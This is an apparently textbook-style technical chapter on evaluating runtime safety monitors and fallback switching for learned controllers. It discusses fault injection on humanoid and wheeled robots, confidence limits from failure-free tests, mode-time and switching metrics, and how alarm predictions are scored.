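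Tian and colleagues also found that a robot can complete its task despite breaking a safety rule along the way. In one case, they changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to its reverse. The robot released the container in the wrong position, which violated a safety rule, but then completed the original task. Across three ways of generating faults, 281 of 1,661 valid runs completed the task despite a violation. Anyone evaluating a monitor should therefore check the whole run for violations, because they may not be visible in the final state.

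### Repeating the test

A monitor can do unusually well or badly in a single scenario by chance, so testers repeat the fault over many randomly varied scenarios. When they compare monitors, they should test each one with the same scenarios and faults. Tsai and Hariri did this for six set-ups, with 108 runs each and the same traffic, routes and fault schedules for every set-up.

Without any monitor, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs (95% confidence interval ±9 percentage points). A conventional Simplex monitor, which watched for collisions and similar dangers, detected none of the mission faults. It used the fallback 1.4 times per run on average, and the success rate was still 44%. A monitor that checked the mission rules only for the car's current state used the fallback about 30 times per run, also with a 44% success rate. The best monitor predicted whether the car could still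 complete its mission after each command. It used the fallback 5.4 times per run and raised the success rate to 73%, while the rate of restricted-zone violations fell from 31% to 15%.

Heavy use of the fallback is not by itself a sign of good protection. The comparison is rather lopsided, though, because Tsai and Hariri chose faults that a collision monitor cannot detect. The 108 runs also share three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are less independent than the confidence intervals assume.

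To check whether a monitor responds proportionately, testers repeat the experiment at several fault intensities and plot how often the fallback takes over and how often a violation occurs. If the response is proportionate, the takeover rate starts to rise at about the intensity where an unmonitored machine would begin to fail, and the violation rate stays low throughout.

### Pushing a humanoid robot

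*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered degrees of freedom. The main controller makes the robot walk, and the fallback tries to bring it to a balanced standstill. The monitor is a neural network that predicts whether the fallback would succeed within three seconds. It switches to the fallback when the predicted outcome is poor or the robot's state is too unlike those in the monitor's training data. The fallback has no proven guarantee, so the recoverable region is an estimate learned from simulated attempts to regain balance.

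The fault was a push of 150 newtons to the pelvis, 250 newtons to the torso or 50 newtons to a foot. Each push lasted a random time between zero and a maximum, which Feng and colleagues raised in steps from 0 to 0.30 s. Many pushes were therefore short even at the highest setting. They ran 4,096 trials at each setting, with and without the monitor.

They then repeated the test with a walking controller degraded by severe noise and blackouts in its sensor data. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a fall and the percentage in which the monitor switched.

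| Longest push | Healthy: falls without monitor | Healthy: falls with monitor | Healthy: switches | Degraded: falls without monitor | Degraded: falls with monitor | Degraded: switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 | 10.6 | 93.3 |
| 0.05 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.2 | 10.9 | 93.1 |
| 0.10 s | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 11.7 | 93.8 |
| 0.15 s | 3.0 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 41.2 | 13.3 | 94.4 |
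| 0.20 s | 5.9 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 43.6 | 16.0 | 94.1 |
| 0.25 s | 8.6 | 7.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 18.3 | 94.3 |
| 0.30 s | 12.2 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 47.8 | 20.8 | 94.8 |

With the healthy controller, the monitor switched nearly as a proportionate monitor should. It raised no false alarms for pushes of up to 0.05 s, when the robot never fell. Switches and falls began at the same push duration and increased together. By contrast, a monitor trained with an earlier method switched in more than 86% of harmless states.

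Many of the switches were still unnecessary. If the monitor switched in every trial that would otherwise have ended in a fall, the rate of unnecessary switches is roughly the switching rate minus the rate of falls without the monitor. Unnecessary switches would then make up about three quarters of all switches at 0.10 s and about 40% at 0.30 s.

The monitor was much better at raising alarms than at preventing falls. At 0.30 s it reduced the number of falls from about 500 to about 366, so nearly three quarters of them still happened. At 0.15 s it reduced them from about 122 to about 106, a difference that could be chance unless the trials with and without the monitor used identical pushes. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining falls to the large random variations in floor friction, robot mass and sensor noise in their simulation. They expect a real robot to fall less often, but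 their hardware demonstration has no failure rates that could confirm this. Another likely cause is that a hard push can take the robot out of the recoverable region before any switch could help.

The results for the degraded controller are harder to judge. Even without a push, the monitor switched in 93% of trials, although only 35% would have ended in a fall. At least 58% of the trials therefore contained a needless intervention. The switching rate was already near its maximum, so it hardly changed as the pushes became longer and the danger grew. The monitor distinguished the bad controller from the good one, but not degrees of danger in the bad one. Counting trials with a switch may be too coarse to show those degrees, since it treats brief and long interventions alike.

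Yet the monitor was more useful with the faulty controller than with the healthy one. It prevented 70% of falls without a push and 57% at the highest setting. With no push, it intervened about four times for each fall it cut from the total, compared with about six times with the healthy controller at the highest setting. A monitor that interrupts nearly every trial can thus prevent more falls per intervention than one that seldom intervenes, if the controller is bad enough. Such frequent interruptions could be acceptable for a robot in development, whose walking software may fail at any time, but a delivery robot would rarely complete a delivery.

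Feng and colleagues also measured how much warning the monitor gave. Under the most severe pushes, an average of 0.58 s passed between a high-confidence prediction of failure and the moment the torso hit the ground. That prediction required a much worse score than triggering a switch does, so the 0.58 s is the time left to limit the damage, for example by bracing for the fall, rather than to keep the robot upright. The average also doesn't show the shortest warnings, which matter most for safety.

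### Reversing a delivery robot's steering

Feng and colleagues varied the fault and kept the monitor's rule the same. In their tests of a small wheeled robot, Jäger and colleagues always reversed the steering and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. Their study shows how much the monitor depends on an accurate model of the robot, but it can't show whether the response grows with the danger because the fault was always the same.

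The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path, a limit chosen with a delivery robot on a pavement in mind. The fallback had two versions, both of which steered towards a point further along the path. The version that drove at 1 m/s could recover from more states, while the one that drove at 1.5 m/s returned to the path faster. The monitor switched if it predicted a state from which neither version could recover.

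The tests began in an idealised simulation based on the same equations used to calculate the recoverable regions. The main controller was the same conventional path follower as the fallback, not a learned controller. To create a fault, the software reversed the main controller's turning command from second 2 to second 5, which steered the robot away from the path. Jäger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of four configurations: the slow fallback, the fast one, both together, and both together without a check on the robot's heading. Each run used a random path made of straight and curved pieces between 1 and 4 m long.

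Predicting only one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough for the monitor to keep the robot within the 1 m limit in all 4,000 runs, although the robot got as far as 0.982 m from the path. The fallback took 2.3 to 2.8 s on average to recover, depending on the configuration. With both fallbacks available, the monitor could leave the main controller in charge for longer. It switched at an average of 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.41 m with only the slow fallback and 0.39 m with only the fast one.

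This result confirms that the switching rule works as predicted when the mathematical model of the robot is accurate. Jäger and colleagues then tested the rule without that condition. They used Gazebo, a more realistic robot simulator, and added wheel slip, sensor noise and a position update that arrived only once a second. The main controller was again a conventional one with a fault. They ran ten simulations for each setting on a circle with a radius of 5 m, using one fallback at a time.

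One-step prediction now failed badly, and the robot ended up as much as 3.3 m from its path. Predicting two or five steps ahead was better but still unsafe. With ten steps, or half a second, the robot again stayed within the limit. The amount of hysteresis made no consistent difference. Ten more runs used a wavy path, both fallbacks, and faults placed at the outermost parts of the curves. In these runs, ten-step prediction kept the robot within 0.894 m of its path.

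The failure occurs because the equations describe a robot that follows every command at once, with no wheel slip, motor delay or limit on acceleration. A real robot that has started to turn the wrong way keeps turning briefly after the fallback takes over, so some states that the monitor counts as recoverable cannot be recovered from. Predicting ten steps ahead, on the assumption that the bad command will continue for half a second, makes the monitor switch earlier. This adds a safety margin but does not correct the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues found the margin by trial, and the original proof does not show that it is large enough.

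They then tested the real robot on circles with radii of 5 m, 2 m and 1.1 m, again with a corrupted conventional controller. They planned five to ten faults at random times for each configuration and circle. The table shows the total results for the slow fallback, the fast one and both together, alongside the largest deviation on the circle in Gazebo.

| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Largest deviation in Gazebo | Largest deviation of the real robot | Interventions by the real robot's monitor | Violations by the real robot |
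|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

Gazebo predicted the trend correctly but underestimated the danger at every setting. The comparison is not exact, because the real robot also drove tighter circles and used both fallbacks together. The ten-step prediction that had passed in Gazebo produced three violations on the real robot, all with both fallbacks available. According to Jäger and colleagues, the violations happened when the monitor switched directly to the fast fallback. Only the fifteen-step prediction had no violations in any configuration.

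Looking five steps ahead instead of one reduced the largest deviation from over 11 m to just over 2 m, but did not make violations rarer. Counting violations alone would therefore have missed part of the improvement. For a robot on a pavement, the larger deviation might mean rolling across the road rather than into a garden.

On the widest circle with a ten-step prediction, the monitor intervened 25 to 28 times in each configuration, although only five to ten faults were planned. It may have returned control while a fault was still active and then had to switch again. Some interventions were false alarms. Jäger and colleagues traced one on the tightest circle, which lasted a single control period, to a sudden jump in the replanned path.

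Jäger and colleagues tested a learned controller only at the end. They trained a neural network to imitate a person driving the robot by remote control, then used it to drive the robot along an urban test track. They set the prediction horizon to twelve steps because ten had proved unsafe. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where jumps in the path caused extra switches.

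All the large-scale evidence in the study therefore concerns a conventional controller with its steering reversed. The safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works, but a neural network may make different mistakes. Reversed steering is a sudden, large and steady error that drives the robot straight across the boundary of the recoverable region. A network might drift slowly or weave back and forth near the boundary, and three runs are too few to show how the monitor performs in those cases.

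### What a test without failures proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

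p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor completes n independent fault-injection runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. With 1,000 runs, the limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. With ten runs, the limit is about 26%, and a monitor that fails one time in five would pass all ten about 11% of the time.

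| Result without a failure | Number | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: healthy robot with no push, false alarms | 4,096 trials | 0.07% |
| Jäger and colleagues: idealised simulation, one configuration | 1,000 runs | 0.30% |
| Jäger and colleagues: real robot, fifteen-step prediction | 70 interventions | 4.2% |
| Jäger and colleagues: Gazebo, one safe setting | 10 runs | 26% |
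| Jäger and colleagues: real robot with the learned controller | 3 runs | 63% |

These limits assume that the runs are independent, which is often doubtful. The 70 interventions on the real robot came from only nine combinations of fallback and circle, and interventions on the same drive share the same floor, battery and sensor errors, so their true limit is higher than 4.2%. Tian and colleagues allow for this by resampling the 12 combinations of task and controller, rather than the 1,600 individual runs, when they estimate the uncertainty of their overall rates. Their most dangerous fault, the early release during a handover, led to a violation in all 200 runs, but those runs covered just one task with two controllers.

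The limits also hold only for the conditions that the tester sampled. In the idealised simulation, one-step prediction passed 1,000 runs in every configuration, but on the real robot the same rule led to 27 violations. The 0.3% limit was correct for random paths, a three-second steering fault and a robot that obeys the equations exactly. Even another million runs of the same simulation would not have extended it to a robot with wheel slip.

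Results from hand-picked faults are even harder to generalize, because the faults are not a random sample. The guard in *AgriSense* rejected all 90 faults, which would give an upper limit of 3.3% on the rate of missed faults if the 90 were a random sample of those that occur in practice. Such a figure could be misleading, because it depends on which faults the testers choose. For example, a separate check on the inputs to the system's neural network rejected all 52 inputs that were missing, out of date or out of step with one another, but accepted all 64 that contained infinite, undefined or extreme values.

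Showing that a monitor fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 failure-free runs. That is feasible in a simulator but seldom on a real machine, so the tightest limits on the failure rate tend to come from the least realistic tests. Testers can learn more from a few real runs by recording how close each one came to a violation. The largest deviation in the idealised simulation left 1.8 cm to spare, so even a small error in the model could have used up the margin. With fifteen-step prediction, the real robot had 32 cm to spare.

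## What do time in each mode and switching frequency show?

Paired runs and injected faults require a simulator or a machine that testers are allowed to put at risk. Time in each mode and switch counts are easier to obtain, because evaluators can compute them from any log that records which controller was active, including logs of normal operation. They measure how much a monitor intervenes. To judge whether it intervenes at the right moments, an evaluator also needs to know when the machine was in danger.

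### The formulas

Suppose a log has N control steps, recorded at f steps per second. Let mₜ be 1 if the fallback is in control at step t and 0 if the learned controller is. Let dₜ be 1 if the machine is in danger at step t, by whatever standard of danger the evaluator has chosen, and 0 if it is not. Let K be the number of forward switches. Then:

- Mode time ratio of the fallback: R = Σmₜ / N
- Switching frequency: F = K × f / N
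- Mean dwell time in the fallback: D = Σmₜ / (f × K)
- Share of fallback time given danger: R_danger = Σmₜdₜ / Σdₜ
- Share of fallback time given no danger: R_safe = Σmₜ(1 − dₜ) / Σ(1 − dₜ)

The mode time ratio of the learned controller is 1 − R.

The mode time ratio R equals F × D, so it combines how often the fallback takes over with how long it stays in control. R also depends on how dangerous the drive was. If p is the share of dangerous steps, then R = p × R_danger + (1 − p) × R_safe.

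Evaluators can split fallback time by other conditions in the same way. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that change between operating modes, counts fallback steps separately for each operating mode and derives an upper limit on their total.

### Two monitors with the same ratio

The following log is invented. A vehicle drives for ten minutes while its computer records ten steps per second, or 6,000 in all. The vehicle is in danger for 600 of these steps, and the fallback is in control for 900. Two very different monitors could produce those totals:

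| | Dangerous steps under the fallback | Safe steps under the fallback | R | R_danger | R_safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 540 of 600 | 360 of 5,400 | 15% | 90% | 6.7% |
| Monitor B | 90 of 600 | 810 of 5,400 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Monitor A responds to danger, but Monitor B uses its fallback for the same share of dangerous time as of safe time, as expected if it switched at random. The two monitors would look equally cautious from the mode time ratio alone.

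The two conditional shares still leave out the order of events. Monitor A left the learned controller in charge for 60 dangerous steps. These could be the first two steps of each of 30 separate dangers, with every switch coming 0.2 s late, or a single six-second danger to which the monitor never responded. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to list when each danger began and when the fallback took over.

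### Thirty short interventions or one long one

The 900 fallback steps amount to 90 s. They could be 30 interventions of 3 s each, which gives a switching frequency of three per minute and a mean dwell time of 3 s. They could also be one intervention of 90 s, which gives a frequency of 0.1 per minute. The mode time ratio is 15% in both cases.

Thirty short interventions are a good sign if the vehicle met 30 brief dangers. If it met only three, the monitor intervened an average of ten times for each, probably because it kept returning control too early. Early returns may also explain the extra interventions Jäger and colleagues saw on their wheeled robot. Each return also risks giving control back to a learned controller that is still failing.

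The single 90 s intervention might be the right response to a long stretch of fog, or the danger might have passed after five seconds and the return condition might have been too strict for the vehicle to meet. The conditional shares help distinguish these cases, because R_safe rises when the fallback stays active long after the danger has passed.

A mean dwell time can hide this problem. Twenty-nine interventions of 1 s and one of 61 s also average 3 s, so evaluators should report the median and the longest intervention too. Chattering could split the same 90 s into 900 single-step interventions, or 90 per minute.

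### Time base, return switches and runs that end early

Two evaluators can get different figures from the same log if they divide by different totals. Suppose the vehicle averages 10 m/s under the learned controller and 2 m/s under the fallback, which mostly brakes. In the invented log, the fallback then covers 180 m of 5,280 m, so its share is 15% by time but only 3.4% by distance. Switches per hour are also ambiguous, because an hour in traffic and an hour on an empty road offer very different numbers of occasions to switch. Including time spent parked or charging in the total makes any monitor look less intrusive.

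Counting return switches doubles the switching frequency for the 30 short interventions, from three per minute to six. Counting only forward switches seems clearer, since each one starts an intervention. If a machine has several fallbacks, its monitor may also switch from one fallback to another without involving the learned controller, as the monitor that Jäger and colleagues built can. Such a switch doesn't start a new intervention, but it can cause its own problems, so an evaluator should list it separately.

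Runs that end early are harder to treat fairly. Suppose one run lasts the full 60 s, with 6 s under the fallback, and another ends in a crash after 5 s, with 4 s under the fallback. Pooling the time from both runs gives a fallback share of 10/65, or 15%, but the crashed run gets little weight because it was short. Averaging the two runs' shares, 10% and 80%, gives 45%, which weights the 5 s run as heavily as the 60 s run.

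Crashes can also make a poor monitor look better than it is, because a car that crashes early has no time left to use the fallback. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs ended early and why. When comparing two monitors in paired runs, they can count only the time before either run ended.

### When the shares mislead

A monitor that switches early can prevent the dangerous states used to score it. Suppose an engineer adjusts monitor A to switch slightly sooner. The vehicle is now in danger for only 100 steps, and the fallback is active for 90 of them, so R_danger is still 90%. Total fallback time is still 900 steps, so the fallback is also active for 810 of the 5,900 safe steps, and R_safe rises from 6.7% to 13.7%. The monitor appears to intervene needlessly more often, even though the vehicle spends less time in danger. If the monitor prevented every dangerous state, R_danger would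 be undefined (zero divided by zero).

An evaluator with a simulator can avoid this by counting a step as dangerous if leaving the learned controller in control from that step would cause a violation within a few seconds. The step at which a monitor makes an early but justified switch then counts as dangerous, even though the vehicle still has plenty of room.

The mode time ratio also depends on how good the learned controller is. If engineers improve the controller so that only 2% of steps are dangerous instead of 10%, and monitor A keeps the same conditional shares, the fallback's mode time ratio falls from 15% to 8.3% even though the monitor hasn't changed. The effect can be extreme, as when Feng and colleagues gave their humanoid robot a degraded walking controller. Comparing two monitors by their mode time ratios therefore makes sense only if both supervise the same learned controller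 in the same scenarios.

Recovery time also raises R_safe. Because of hysteresis, the fallback usually keeps control for a while after the danger has passed, and those steps count as safe. If monitor A made 30 interventions, each had an average of 18 dangerous steps and 12 safe ones. All 360 safe steps could then be recovery, at 1.2 s per intervention, and none of the interventions needless. Giving recovery its own label solves this if the label has a time limit. Without a limit, all the safe time after an intervention could count as recovery, even if the monitor never returned control.

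### Decision intervals and return regions on a drone

Designers influence the time spent in each mode by setting how often the monitor decides and how far the machine must recover before the learned controller takes over again. *SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), is an early and unusually explicit treatment of both settings. They presented a programming framework for robots with runtime monitors and used it to build a drone that patrols a simulated city.

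The monitor decides once per interval Δ. It switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. Looking two intervals ahead ensures that the fallback can act at least once before the drone could leave the safe set. The monitor returns control to the learned controller when the drone enters a smaller return region, from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ.

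A longer interval makes the monitor more conservative. One of the paper's program listings sets the interval, Δ, to 150 ms, so the monitor looks 0.3 s ahead. A drone flying steadily at 4 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time. Doubling the interval doubles that distance, so the fallback takes over further from every obstacle. Desai and colleagues say that a short interval and a large return region give the learned controller more time in charge but can also cause more switching, because both narrow the gap between the forward and return switching boundaries. They left the choice to the programmer and did not measure switching at different settings.

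For the drone's flight controller, they chose the largest return region that their rules allow. By their definitions, this region contains exactly the states in which the monitor would not make a forward switch to the fallback, so the two boundaries coincide and there is no hysteresis. They prove that the learned controller keeps control for at least one interval after each return, but with an interval of 150 ms, that would still permit chattering.

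The battery monitor on the same drone, by contrast, makes the drone land when the charge might otherwise become too low for a safe landing, and returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

In one test, the drone flew a short route in 10 s under the unverified controller alone, but sometimes collided. It took 24 s under the fallback alone and 14 s with the monitor switching between them. If each controller kept to its own average speed, the fallback flew for roughly 6.9 of the 14 s, or about half the time.

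Yet in a much longer simulation, the learned controller was in control more than 96% of the time. The drone flew between random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,505 km. Desai and colleagues counted 109 disengagements, or about one per hour and one every 14 km. They define a disengagement as a case where a fallback took control and avoided a potential failure. The fallback's share of the time was probably higher on the short route (50%, compared with under 4% here) because that route had tight turns near obstacles.

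The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time. If the 109 disengagements do not include these crashes, almost a quarter of the necessary switches failed. A reader who knew only that the learned controller was in charge 96% of the time might have concluded that the system was working well.

We cannot tell from these figures how long each intervention lasted. Four per cent of 104 hours is a little over four hours, which would allow up to 2.3 minutes per disengagement. That is very long for a manoeuvre around an obstacle. Some of the time may have been spent on landings, or on forward switches that did not count as disengagements because they did not avert a failure.

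### Return thresholds on a microgrid

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, measured how the return rule affects dwell time. Their microgrid, a small electricity network with its own sources and consumers, had solar panels and, in some configurations, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar panels' inverter voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The fallback was a conventional voltage controller.

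The monitor uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that the fallback never allows to fall below zero once it is positive. Each control period η lasts 3.2 ms. The monitor makes the forward switch if h might reach zero by the end of the next period, after allowing for the error in its prediction, or if the state is too close to the limits within which that prediction holds. It makes the return switch when

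h(x) ≥ m × η × |ḣ(x)|

where ḣ is the rate at which h is changing and m is a whole number greater than 1. In words, h must be large enough to stay positive for another m periods at its present rate of change. The state must also be far enough from the operating limits to stay within them for m periods. A larger m therefore means more hysteresis. The rule does not guarantee m periods without another forward switch. Damare and colleagues note that a worst-case rule could guarantee this, but might leave the fallback in control for longer than desired.

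To check that the monitor did not switch to the fallback too early, one experiment used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 periods, about 9 ms before the voltage would have exceeded the limit at 130.2 periods.

With the trained network, runs from 100 ordinary starting states produced no forward switches, so the fallback's mode time ratio was zero. A disconnected monitor would have had the same score. To test the return rule, Damare and colleagues had to find starting states from which the network would break the voltage limit. They applied an attack method to 100,000 starting states and found eight in the first configuration, six in the second and five in the third. The monitor prevented the violation every time and later returned control to the network. The table shows how many control periods the fallback stayed in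 charge on average.

| m | Solar panels only | With diesel generator | With generator and battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 (22 ms) | 7 (22 ms) | 8 (26 ms) |
| 3 | 11 (35 ms) | 13 (42 ms) | 14 (45 ms) |
| 4 | 16 (51 ms) | 17 (54 ms) | 19 (61 ms) |

Raising m from 2 to 4 more than doubled the dwell time. With only the solar panels connected, total fallback time over the eight attacks rose from 56 to 128 periods. Each run lasted 10 s, or 3,125 periods, so the mode time ratio rose from about 0.2% to 0.5%, although the dangers were the same.

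The totals match one intervention per attack at every setting. Even the mildest setting caused no repeated switches, so the extra hysteresis did not reduce their number. The longer stays in fallback mode gave the network more data for retraining. The result might be different on a noisier system or with a network that kept making errors after control returned to it.

### Maximising the learned controller's time

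Many designers aim to maximise the learned controller's mode time ratio. Maderbacher and colleagues make this an explicit but soft requirement of their adaptive Simplex design, while safety is a hard requirement that the system must always meet. Safety has to come first because a monitor that never switched to the fallback would score 100% on the soft requirement.

They increase this time by expanding the recoverable region during operation. The software tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the predicted state and from a small box of states around it. If the proof succeeds, the software adds these states to the region and lets the learned controller's command through. If the proof fails, the software can search for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known region, and add it to the fallback. The fallback takes over only if these attempts fail.

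Maderbacher and colleagues tested the first of these steps on a simulated racing car whose fallback steers to the middle of the track and stops. They varied the size of the box over 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, starting with no known recoverable region:

| Box size | Uses of the fallback | Extensions of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
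| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

A larger box covers more states per proof, so the software needs fewer proofs. But it is also more likely to contain a state from which the fallback cannot recover, in which case the whole proof fails and the fallback has to take over. Going from the smallest box to the largest more than doubled the use of the fallback, although the danger on the track was the same, so some of this use reflects the difficulty of the proof.

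The switching rule selects a controller anew in each cycle. If each use of the fallback lasted one cycle, the learned controller ran between 98.2% and 99.2% of the time. The counts do not show whether the 123 uses were scattered around the track or came in a few long stretches.

Expanding the region during a test makes mode times harder to compare across laps. The software needed many proofs in the first lap and about 40 per lap later, so the monitor was more permissive in the last lap than in the first. Averaging over all the laps would mix results from different versions of the monitor. Patching takes much longer than expanding the region. Ten laps with patching took 4 hours to simulate on one track and 18 hours on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend patching in a simulator before deployment.

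Frequent switching can also be appropriate. In a second test, the software controlled the water flowing into a pair of connected tanks, neither of which was allowed to fill above 0.8 m. One main controller always kept the inflow high. The software soon ran out of states to add to the recoverable region, but the fallback still intervened often, switching rapidly while the tanks were nearly full, because the main controller would otherwise have overfilled them. Another main controller never let any water in, and the fallback intervened periodically, each time at the last moment when it could still refill the second tank before a deadline. The fallback was the same in both cases, so the difference in switching came from the main controllers.

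### Why the fallback took over

Even a full record of the time spent in each mode can omit the reason for each switch. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in adaptive cruise control. The study's safety filter keeps the car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and falls back to full braking only when it finds no acceptable command.

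Zhou and colleagues separately measured the share of steps in which the filter corrected the command, the average size of the correction, the share of steps under the fallback, and the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They simulated 2,400 runs of up to 50 s for each method, with 11 learned controllers and one conventional one. The runs varied the car's weight, engine strength and brake strength, the slope of the road, and the behaviour of the vehicle ahead. A run counted as safe if the car kept its distance throughout and did not collide.

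The table shows four of the nine methods. The one-model filter uses a single model of the car, and the eight-model filter requires each command to be safe under eight models. The adaptive filter adjusts its safety margin and its choice of models based on its recent prediction errors. Commands range from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration.

| Method | Safe runs | Steps corrected | Steps under fallback | Mean correction | Jerk (m/s³) |
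|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.88 |
| One-model filter | 74.4% | 8.11% | 0.60% | 0.0177 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive filter | 94.3% | 6.63% | 0.95% | 0.0183 | 3.24 |
| Eight-model filter | 99.0% | 8.02% | 0.73% | 0.0179 | 3.03 |

The one-model filter used the fallback least but was the least safe of the three, possibly because it does not detect danger when the real car is heavier than its model. The adaptive filter corrected fewer steps than the eight-model filter, so counting interventions alone would make it look gentler. But its corrections were roughly a quarter larger per corrected step, and its jerk was higher.

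The unfiltered car appears smoothest when measured by jerk, but 904 of its 2,400 runs ended early in a collision. Zhou and colleagues warn that these shortened runs distort the comparison. The filtered cars never collided, so their runs are all the same length and comparisons among them are unaffected.

Zhou and colleagues did not initially log why the fallback took over, so they repeated part of the study with extra logging that left every action unchanged. In 180 test runs with the adaptive filter, the fallback was in control for 1,241 of 90,000 steps. In 808 of these, no command could have satisfied all the filter's constraints. In the other 433, about a third of the fallback time, an acceptable command existed but the optimisation software failed to find it. While the fallback was braking, the car broke the distance rule in 276 of the 808 steps without an acceptable command, but in none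 of the 433 steps caused by the software failure.

The fallback was in control 1.4% of the time, but it took over at least once in 145 of the 180 runs (81%). A passenger would probably notice the second figure more. A more reliable optimiser could remove up to a third of the fallback time without making the filter less responsive to danger. Engineers with only the original records might have relaxed the safety margin instead.

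## How is the prediction of unsafe states scored?

The monitor has to switch to the safe fallback before danger arises, so it relies on prediction. It uses the data recorded so far to predict whether the machine will break a given safety rule within a fixed period, called the horizon. If it predicts a violation, it raises an alarm.

Evaluators often test these predictions without connecting the alarm to a fallback. Because the learned controller keeps control, the recording shows whether it broke the rule, and evaluators can tell a correct alarm from a false one without paired runs. However, the test cannot show whether switching to the fallback would have helped.

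### Precision, recall and lead time

Each prediction has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an alarm before a real violation, and a false positive (FP) is an alarm with no violation to come. A false negative (FN) is a violation without an alarm, and a true negative (TN) is silence when nothing is wrong. The usual scores are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
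- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of dangers that raise an alarm
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single score that is high only if both are high

Lead time is the time between a correct warning and the violation it predicts.

Suppose the example car drives at 10 m/s and hits an obstacle at second 50. The monitor makes one prediction per second, with a horizon of 5 s:

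| Time of prediction | Collision within 5 s? | Alarm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 s and 14–44 s | No | No | 43 true negatives |
| 12–13 s | No | Yes | 2 false positives |
| 45–47 s | Yes | No | 3 false negatives |
| 48–49 s | Yes | Yes | 2 true positives |

Per time step, the monitor has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. It is right in 45 of 50 steps, an accuracy of 90%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have the same accuracy, because only 5 of the 50 steps are unsafe.

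Scoring by episode treats the drive as a single case with a collision and an alarm, so precision and recall are both 100%. They would still be 100% if the monitor had raised only the false alarm at second 12. Episode scoring can also penalize a monitor more than step scoring does, because one brief false alarm in a drive without a collision makes the whole episode a false positive.

Neither count measures whether the warning came in time. The first correct alarm came at second 48, so the lead time was 2 s. On a dry road, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 1 s of warning, so the fallback could have stopped it. On a slippery road where it brakes at 2 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, or 2.5 s of warning, so it would crash even though the alarm would count as correct.

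The prediction horizon also limits how early a monitor can warn of danger. With a horizon of 2 s, a monitor could score perfectly on the slippery road and never prevent a collision. For monitors that switch to a fallback, it seems best to count each danger once, credit only alarms that leave the fallback enough time, and report the number of separate false alarms per hour.

### Robustness as a margin to violation

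Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time, such as "for the next five steps, always stay more than 2 m from the obstacle". Its robustness value measures by how much the machine keeps such a rule (positive) or breaks it (negative).

For a rule with "always", the robustness is the smallest margin in the period. If d(k) is the distance at step k and c is the required distance, then

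ρ = min [d(k) − c], over all steps k in the horizon.

Suppose a monitor forecasts distances of 6.0, 4.5, 3.2, 2.6 and 2.9 m. With a required distance of 2 m, the margins are 4.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9 m, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.6 m. If the fourth distance were 1.7 m, the robustness would be −0.3 m, however large the other margins were.

A rule with "eventually" takes the largest margin instead, because the rule only has to hold once. Two rules joined by "and" take the smaller of their values. This can mislead if one rule is measured in metres and the other in degrees, since the smaller number may not belong to the rule that is closer to being broken. Designers should therefore put the margins on comparable scales first.

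### Predicting violations in unfamiliar conditions

Some monitors, including one of those tested on runway images, raise an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that unfamiliar data need not lead to a violation. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced motion very unlike that in training, but the network still controlled the cart well enough to keep the robustness high, so an alarm would have been unnecessary.

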